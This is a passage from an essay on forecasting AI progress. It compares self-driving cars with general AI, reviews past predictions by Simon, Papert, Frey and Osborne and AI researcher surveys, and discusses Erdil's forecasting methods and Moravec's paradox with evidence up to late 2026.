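Steven Byrnes, replying to Bouchard, accepted the facts but questioned the timescale. The end of 2035 was then twelve years away. Twelve years earlier, in December 2011, neural networks were a minor part of AI research, and a network with ten layers and 60 million parameters would have seemed enormous. He argued that another subfield could grow from almost nothing in the same time, and that it might produce AGI even if the methods of 2023 could not drive a car. Byrnes said he was arguing against confident scepticism, not for expecting AGI by 2035. His argument can't support a stronger conclusion, because it would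 apply to almost any technology that doesn't exist today.

Chris Leong doubted that self-driving cars added any information. Anyone familiar with language models already knew that the models were unreliable and had presumably allowed for that in their forecast. The open question was whether researchers could fix the unreliability, and Leong did not see why the state of self-driving would settle it.

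The most direct challenge to the assumed order was Kokotajlo's (2023) *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, published a few months before Bouchard's post. Kokotajlo suspected that people ranked AGI as the harder problem because it sounded more exciting. He noted that a car has to carry its computer. By his rough estimate, a neural network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and reduce its range by 6%, and one a hundred times larger would be infeasible for at least a decade. A company that wants a larger language model, however, can buy more chips and connect them. He also thought that mistakes are tolerable in most of the tasks AGI involves, while a driving error can be fatal.

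Bouchard thought the best objection was the one about the car's onboard computer, but he wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of one car with processors to see whether that worked. One reply to the LessWrong copy of the post, *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, was that rebuilding a whole fleet this way would be absurd. That is true, but one car would be enough to show that AI can drive. The price of hardware therefore explains late deployment better than it explains a late capability date.

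Kokotajlo's comparison has a similar flaw, because it sets a capability against a level of deployment. He defines AGI as a program that can replace any remote worker and outperform the best of them, but his robotaxi milestone is a million ordinary rides a day with nobody supervising them. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day, so his AGI could arrive long before his robotaxi milestone even if AI had learned to drive first.

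He also raised a good argument against his own view. Remote workers do many different things, and at least a few of them are probably harder than driving. The inequality supports this objection, since adding abilities to a set can only make its date later. He answered that AI would be speeding up AI research long before it could do everything remote workers do, and that none of the tasks in that research looked harder to him than driving safely. But his confidence in the order wavered. When a reader showed him that the distance covered by Cruise's cars was growing about tenfold a year, he conceded that robotaxis were easier than he had thought. After a newspaper reported that Cruise employed 1.5 workers for every car, he returned to his original view.

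### The order so far

AI did not have to fully master driving before it could do serious professional work. By late 2026, AI systems were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more and had proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, but no car could drive itself everywhere a person can drive. Brooks, who remains sceptical of language models in general, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field.

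Limited driving, at Level 4, did come before most of the professional work that AI does now. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The record does show that AI can do much of the work in a profession before it reaches Level 5. It doesn't show that AI can take over the whole profession, since a software task, for example, is only part of a programmer's job.

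This record weakens Bouchard's argument more than Brooks's. Bouchard assumed that AI would gain abilities in roughly a single order, with driving before most others. An AI that can prove a hard theorem but can't drive through a snowstorm doesn't fit that order, so the lack of a Level 5 car is now weak evidence about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work. Brooks's inequality still holds, since AI that can do everything a person can won't arrive before AI that can drive wherever a person can.

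If AI can do professional work before it can drive, though, the gap may not last long. A reader of Kokotajlo observed that designing a robotaxi is work that people do at computers. If engineers could in principle build a Level 5 car, an AI that can do all remote work could write the driving software and send the plans for the car to a factory. Level 5 cars would then follow after a delay for manufacturing and road testing. The longer such an AI works on Level 5 without success, the harder it will be to believe that it can do everything a remote engineer can.

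## How have judgements of task difficulty misled forecasters?

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that computers would probably match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but that matching human eyes, hands and legs would take much longer (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). An AI that proves theorems but can't drive through a snowstorm fits that order quite well. Simon was roughly right about the order but badly wrong about the timing, since problem-solving took more than six decades. Later forecasters often got the order wrong as well as the timing, and many of them underestimated what machines could do.

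### Thinking in ten years, seeing in a summer

Simon's confidence came from a handful of programs. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he separated well-structured problems, which people can put into numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is an ill-structured problem because the goal is vague and the work is in words. Computers had so far handled mostly well-structured problems, but Simon thought they would soon handle ill-structured ones too. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved mathematical theorems using heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Other programs designed small electric motors, composed music and played checkers fairly well.

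On this evidence, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the lecture. The theorem prediction took almost as long to come true, if the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra was important enough to count.

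His forecasts then grew broader. In 1960 he predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, predicted that they would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Neither forecast came true, but Simon never really conceded. When a computer scientist asked him for the source of the chess prediction, he replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). According to Langlois, Simon held that only the chess forecast had failed, and only by a factor of four. With an error of that size, AI lawyers forecast to arrive in five years would take twenty.

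He mistakenly assumed that success on small, tidy problems was most of the way to success on large, untidy ones. Checkers has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a good sick-leave policy depends on knowing what employees will resent and what a few of them will abuse, and no program in 1957 contained that knowledge. Karpathy made a similar mistake when he saw a faultless ride around 2014 as a sign that driverless cars were close.

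Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were just as hopeful about computer vision. In July 1966 Seymour Papert proposed that the laboratory's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". Their program would pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background that month, then move on in August to patterned objects and busier backgrounds, and then to things like tools and cups. Papert chose the task partly because he could divide it among people working separately. Computers did not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

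Papert's plan for a summer vision project at MIT allowed only about a month to get from recognising plain bricks to recognising cups on a cluttered table. The plan was narrower than solving vision in a summer, which is how people often retell it, but it still underestimated the difficulty. This was probably because people can see a cup without effort, and, as the roboticist Hans Moravec later argued, the ease of a task for a person is a poor guide to the computation it requires.

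### A program that only plays chess

Unlike Simon, who expected too much of chess programs, Douglas Hofstadter underestimated them. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue could only play chess. It won by examining around 200 million positions a second and using a good deal of chess knowledge from its builders. Hofstadter had expected general intelligence to come before mastery of chess. He gave no date, so he was wrong only about the order. Strong human players rely on judgement and a feel for patterns, and he assumed that a machine would need these too.

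The fact that people use their general understanding of the world to do a task has been a poor guide to whether a machine needs that understanding to do it. People who think that only an AGI could drive everywhere are claiming that driving does require it, and they may turn out to be right.

### Work that nobody could write rules for

To explain which jobs computers had changed since the 1960s, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks for which a programmer can write explicit rules. They classed truck driving as non-routine. They noted that most adults can easily steer through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but nobody can state the rules for doing either. Levy and Murnane repeated the point in *The New Division of Labor* (2004)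 with the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. So many factors affect the turn that they found it hard to imagine a set of rules for it.

They were right that nobody would write those rules. Engineers instead built programs that learned from examples, and had already done so for handwriting. Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that their neural-network system was reading several million cheques a day. The forecast about driving was much more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public sixteen years after the book came out, and its cars still have trouble with closed lanes. The book was therefore a useful warning against expecting driverless cars by 2015.

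Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne knew about Google's early self-driving cars when they wrote *The Future of Employment* (2013). In it, they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They met with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine ratings in a government database of job requirements, and used it to give every occupation a probability. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

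The nine ratings stood for three "engineering bottlenecks" that Frey and Osborne expected to hold machines back:

- perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity or work in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence, such as originality
- social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion and care for others

Driving needs little originality or negotiation, so the model gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation and heavy truck drivers 79%. It gave mathematicians 4.7%, developers of software applications 4.2%, writers 3.8% and lawyers 3.5%. Some desk jobs also scored high, with accountants and paralegals both at 94%.

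The forecast for taxis looks reasonable, if early. The forecasts for creative and scientific work look much worse, because by late 2026 AI was writing large amounts of software and proving theorems. Frey and Osborne could fairly defend their percentages by replying that they rated whole occupations, that two decades from 2013 runs to 2033, and that mathematicians still have jobs. Their order is harder to defend, because it put originality among the last things that machines would manage.

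The model applied the group's opinions about 70 jobs consistently to the other 632, so it could not correct any shared misjudgement about originality and instead spread it through the whole ranking. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) repeated the labelling exercise with a larger number of AI and robotics experts, and with people outside the field. Compared with the outsiders, the experts considered fewer occupations at risk and expected human-level AI to arrive decades later.

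In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included finding faces in a picture, transcribing speech, and using a vehicle's sensors to locate other cars. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said the same year that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

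Ng's rule described well what AI could do in 2016, when companies mostly trained networks on labelled examples, because judgements that take a second are easy to label. But it works badly as a limit, because language models now write essays and programs that take people hours. The rule can also make a job look easier than it is. A driver's judgements mostly take less than a second, but a trip requires thousands of them, and one mistake can kill somebody. Ng was writing about what AI could do "right now", so people who treated his rule as a ten-year forecast are partly to blame for its failure.

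### What AI researchers expected, task by task

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the same list of tasks several times, which makes their forecasts easier to check than a remark in a lecture. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers answered questions in 2016 about 32 milestones, and expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. The group repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with what AI had done by 2023.

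| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
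| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

The 2016 forecasts were about right on average because the researchers expected too little progress in one area and too much in another. Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, and most of the misses were small. Nearly all of the early milestones involved language, speech or code, while the overdue ones included laundry and several video games. Someone who used the average to forecast AI for lawyers would therefore have been too pessimistic.

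The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached by then. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. AI had already reached three of the nine before the researchers answered the survey. For example, they predicted that AI would beat poker champions in 2027, although it had done so in 2019.

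Some of this lopsidedness comes from the date of Alexander's scoring. None of the 2022 medians fell before 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could be early or pending, but not late. The scoring date doesn't explain why so many milestones came so far ahead of schedule, or why the researchers predicted their order so poorly. The correlation between the expected order and the actual one was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. *Angry Birds*, the task they expected AI to master first, was still pending.

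Alexander suspects that many of the researchers gave easy-sounding tasks a few years, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty, regardless of the year, rather than really forecasting. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later. If the researchers had held a settled view of each task, the dates would have changed only in response to news, which in those years was mostly of faster progress. Their habit did little harm in 2016, when the medium tasks really were five to ten years away.

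Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date by which respondents gave machines even odds of doing every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier but was still nearly 70 years later than the date for every task. The gap had been 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.

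A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied that a 50% chance was 34 years away. Since the forecast doubled with the form of the question, respondents can't have had a very firm view of how hard the work is.

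The 2023 respondents also thought work like their own would be especially hard to automate. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, then one in the sciences. They expected that robots would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, but that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems for top journals and 27 to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI had solved problems of that kind by 2026, about 24 years earlier than they expected.

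Newer surveys may be harder to score. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If AI manages the software but not the novels, it will be hard to say which forecasts were right. One reader also argues that the summary misreports what the experts answered.

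### The same forecasters, wrong in both directions

Perhaps AI researchers are simply poor forecasters. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to come due.

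Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). AI did better on all three than the forecasters expected. The superforecasters had given the actual results chances of 9%, 7% and 20% respectively, and the experts 21%, 25% and 44%. In July 2025 AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

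In the same exercise, these forecasters were too pessimistic about AI tests and too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide facilities would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times. They were also too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Correcting all their forecasts for optimism would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

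### Erdil's two methods

Ege Erdil thinks many of these errors arise because forecasters assume that the next tasks to be automated will resemble what machines do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes a passage in which Frey and Osborne tie automation to a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency. He also discusses economists who, in the late 2010s, described AI as a machine for making predictions because the best systems of the time did that. Finally, he reproduces a table from Ng's article that omits programming, mathematics, image generation and reading comprehension, all of which mattered a great deal by 2025.

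The quotation is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, who also argued that large data sets were letting machines do things nobody could write rules for. That is why they rated drivers so differently from Levy and Murnane. But this supports Erdil's wider point, since they expanded the range of tasks they considered automatable only enough to include what machine learning could do in 2013.

Erdil finds the same habit in a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable. He then assumes that costs fall by about 15% on the resulting 4.6% of work. Erdil considers this reasonable if AI remains like today's language models "but better". He objects that the calculation leaves out work that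 AI cannot do at all today but will probably learn to do within ten years.

He therefore recommends choosing a method according to whether AI can already do the task to some extent. If it can, a forecaster can measure how fast it is improving and extend the trend. If it can't do the task at all, there is no trend to extend, and a score that has stayed near zero may suggest a wait of centuries. The forecaster should then judge the task's inherent difficulty by asking how much computation it needs, how much data exists to learn from, and how easily a system can find out whether it has succeeded.

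For cognitive tasks, Erdil starts with the human brain, which shows that such work is physically possible. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches thirty after about 10^9 seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10^24 operations. Companies already train models with more computation than that, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution produced the brain's method using at most 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil derives from the laws of thermodynamics.

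Suppose that researchers have used 10^30 operations so far, and that the total they need is equally likely to fall within any power of ten from there to 10^45. If they use a thousand times more by 2030, they cover three of the fifteen powers, so the chance of success is

P = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but argues that the true chance is higher because companies can make up for a worse way of learning by using more computation. The result depends heavily on treating every power of ten as equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. It also doesn't predict a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions that Erdil himself has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away.

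The method is more useful for ranking tasks. Erdil expects AI to do well first at tasks for which it has plenty of data and evolution has not made people highly efficient. On this view, scientific reasoning should be easier to automate than seeing and moving, although an influential study of language models had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist them. He published this in March 2025, four months before the Olympiad result, and AI proved much harder theorems in 2026. This was a success for the method, though AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote.

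### How well does the diagnosis fit?

Levy and Murnane, Frey and Osborne, and the readers who treated Ng's rule as a limit all fit Erdil's account, but Simon doesn't. He expected machines to go from playing checkers to doing the work of a company's executives, which is not a small step to a similar task. He reasoned from a theory of how minds solve problems, which is closer to Erdil's second method than to his first, and the theory left out most of what an executive knows. A comparison with the brain would have helped both Simon and Papert, since the fastest computers of the mid-1960s fell short of Erdil's figure for the brain by a factor of more than a hundred million. But nobody then had a good estimate of how much computation the brain does.

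Trends would have helped forecasters with chess. Programs could already play basic chess in 1957, so by Erdil's rule forecasters should have extrapolated from past progress, but there was no record of it yet. By 1990 there was, and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the improvement in chess programs, expecting one to beat the best human players by 2000.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 made a different mistake. Language models could already answer questions and write simple code, so a forecaster could have extrapolated from that progress. The researchers seem not to have looked at it, and even predicted future dates for things AI had already done. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that just continued the current trend did better than the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. On this evidence, people underestimated AI at least partly because they extrapolated too little.

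When people do pay attention to recent scores, short-range forecasts can be very good. At the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted how AI would score on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on open-ended machine-learning problems. They were somewhat too high on programming (88% against 81%) and too low on computer use (60% against 73%). Their only bad miss was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They did worse outside the benchmarks, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

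A forecaster who applies Erdil's division to a profession has to decide which side the profession is on. AI can draft a contract, so perhaps it already does legal work to some extent and the forecaster can extrapolate from the trend. Or perhaps a lawyer's job is mostly winning a client's trust and knowing what to leave out of the contract, in which case progress in drafting is weak evidence of progress in the rest of the job. Forecasters of self-driving cars had the same problem. Cars could already drive themselves for long stretches by 2007, so extrapolation looked like the right method, but people extrapolated from races and demonstrations when what mattered was how far a car could go without a serious mistake.

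### Famous failures are a selected sample

Most of these forecasters had no direct measure of how hard a task was for a machine, so they used a substitute. Papert seems to have used how much effort the task takes a person, and Hofstadter the abilities a person uses to do it. Levy and Murnane asked whether anyone could state the rules. Each substitute worked for some tasks and failed when engineers found a method that didn't depend on it. This is some reason to distrust confident claims that law will be easy for AI because it is all text, or impossible because it takes judgement.

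Simon's failed forecasts don't show how often forecasts of automation fail, because people repeat them for having failed so badly. AGIRecord has a page on the 1965 forecast, *simon-1965*, that explains why it was incorrect. Simon's 1960 essay also predicted that automation would move people out of routine factory work and into maintenance, design, management and personal service. Langlois thinks those predictions hold up remarkably well, but they are much less well known. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether past hype about AI should make people discount forecasts today. He found that the hype was real between 1956 and 1973, but that the best-known quotations make it look more extreme than it was.

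It is also hard to build a fairer sample from old books and reports. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score, or that nobody could find the information needed to check them. Surveys and tournaments avoid much of this problem because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. Their errors don't consistently run in one direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. In the forecasts from 2022, the errors about AI mostly came from expecting progress to be too slow.

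## Are tasks that people find easy hard for machines?

When Seymour Papert set his summer workers to build a visual system, nobody had a good idea of how much computation it takes to see a cup. Hans Moravec began to find out in the early 1970s, while working on robot vision under the AI pioneer John McCarthy. His programs compared images to judge distance, and the laboratory's computer was far too slow to run them in real time. McCarthy believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and researchers lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating by 1974 that a machine would need about a trillion operations a second, a million times what the laboratory had.

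According to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), programs that only had to reason worked about as well and as fast as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

### Moravec's explanation

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brooks and others made similar observations in the 1980s, but the idea is now known as Moravec's paradox.

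Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have needed to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain does it badly. People don't notice how well they see because everyone else sees just as well. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", supported by a much larger body of unconscious knowledge. In a reply to critics on an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, he said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious part of thought.

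To estimate how much computing power perception needs, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckons that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

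1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated the whole brain's power at 100 trillion instructions a second by scaling up from the retina, which has about 1/100,000 of the brain's volume. His 1988 estimate was 10 trillion because he had scaled by the number of nerve cells instead. He thought chess supported the newer estimate, since Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat Kasparov, and he found it plausible that a champion could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because he had no separate measure of how much of Kasparov's brainpower could be applied to chess.

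Moravec thought the brain was far more efficient at some tasks than others. In 1991 he estimated that an ordinary computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less powerful at perception and movement.

Moravec expected machines to master perception once the hardware was cheap enough, and in 1988 he predicted that a $10,000 computer would match the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he compared human abilities to a landscape that was slowly flooding. The water had covered arithmetic and reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, which were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half-century.

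Computing hardware arrived more or less when Moravec predicted, but robots are late. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, judges a single H100, a common data-centre chip, to be similar to the brain in raw processing power, though one cost well over $10,000 when new. In 1991 Moravec expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook meals to appear between about 2000 and 2010. He also expected human-like reasoning about everyday things to come last, in the 2030s, after robots had learned to perceive a room and simulate what might happen in it. Instead, language models learned to reason about everyday things from text, years before any robot could be trusted to cook in a kitchen.

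### Erdil's version

A skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Erdil points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own explanation starts from the small amount of information a genome can store.

The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If recording the strength of each takes one byte, recording them all takes 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is some 250,000 times too small to hold that much data, even if the whole genome coded for the brain. The genome has room for a general layout, some basic instincts and a method of learning. People have to learn the rest during their lives, so evolution can improve the brain mainly by improving how it learns.

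The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different lesson from a similar calculation. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) finds that the genome is too small, by a factor of about a million, to specify every connection in the brain. But he emphasises how much animals can do without learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species. A small genome can produce such skills if it encodes rules for wiring the brain instead of listing every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops this into a model with two loops, in which evolution adjusts the rules and each animal then learns within its lifetime. If Zador is right, evolution supplied part of the ability to walk, so the computation in a single lifetime is a poor guide to how hard walking is to reproduce.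 This complicates Erdil's account but doesn't change his ranking of tasks, because seeing and moving are still the skills that depend most on what animals inherit.

Erdil thinks the brain's remaining advantage over AI is its learning methods, but these are not better for every task. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

The brain's methods should be best for skills that are both old and vital. Evolution is slow, and even laboratory bacteria can need hundreds of generations before antibiotic resistance becomes common. It also improves a skill only if animals that are better at it leave more descendants. Communication fails this second condition because an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly. Sight and movement meet both conditions, while research-level reasoning is too new for evolution to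 have improved it much. Erdil acknowledges that this assumes there were better designs for evolution to find.

Erdil thinks that people misjudge how hard the old skills are because they vary so little in them. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He says people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest, so chess looks harder than speaking, and speaking looks harder than controlling one's muscles. He believes the true order is the reverse. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that playing chess far better than people do isn't computationally hard, and that Magnus Carlsen stands out because people in general are bad at it.

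Erdil therefore suggests that the wider the gap between the median person and the best after the same amount of training, the sooner we should expect AI to automate the task. He offers this as one signal among many. It is hard to use because few people have spent as long on chess as a grandmaster has, and because the size of the gap depends on what one measures. Two drivers may seem equally good on an ordinary trip even if one crashes five times as often as the other.

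### Two years later

In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to list work that AI would automate relatively early, in part or in full:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He didn't think working in person was enough to protect a job, because teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need especially fine perception or dexterity. He gave no dates, so only the order he predicted can be checked.

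Mathematics has gone as he expected. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, showing that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes that proof, which a computer has checked.

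Programming also fits Erdil's list. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Art is harder to assess because no test settles whether a novel is good. Management is also harder to assess, since Erdil expected people to keep their jobs and use AI to do more.

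Automation of physical work is behind, but it is advancing quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is much more predictable than the space under someone's sink, so this result is weak evidence about automating plumbing.

General-purpose language models can also control robots now. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

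Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already done well with real robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was impressive by the fifth try. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. It succeeded 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional control software, and each attempt cost about $5. Toropov's company sells datasets to AI developers, so it has an interest in the field, but the gap is large.

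Language models still reason better than they control movement, an example of Moravec's paradox. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, covers a simulated contest between four language models and specialised robot software. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot easily.

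This weakness may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the tasks in five benchmarks on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. Their share grew from 17% to 25% over a whole year, and then reached 43% only three months later. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year but then improved sharply. By late November, language models held the top two places in the ranking, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

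Much recent progress has reversed the order Moravec expected. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this progress to 2023, when Google trained a model that handled text and images to produce robot actions directly. What a model has learned from text, such as what a pot is for, can therefore help a robot that has seen few pots.

Erdil's order has held so far. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes some of what a robot mechanic or plumber would still lack. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Robots also have to handle floppy materials, find safe footing in a cluttered room, and change their plans when a bolt sticks. As of September 2026, Newman knew of no robot that people could try for themselves,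 as they had with ChatGPT, and he warned that a demonstration video may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful, and that AI researchers repeat it as a fact although nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a fair sample is for people and for machines. Researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them. Nobody discusses noughts and crosses, because it is easy for both people and machines, or predicting hit songs, because it is hard for both and little progress happens. People remember the tasks where the two differ, such as playing football, which is easy for people, and searching the web, which is easy for machines.

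An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four possible groups. Knowing that a task is easy for people then tells us nothing about whether it is easy for machines, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers remember every task on which people and machines differ, but only 5 from each group on which they agree.

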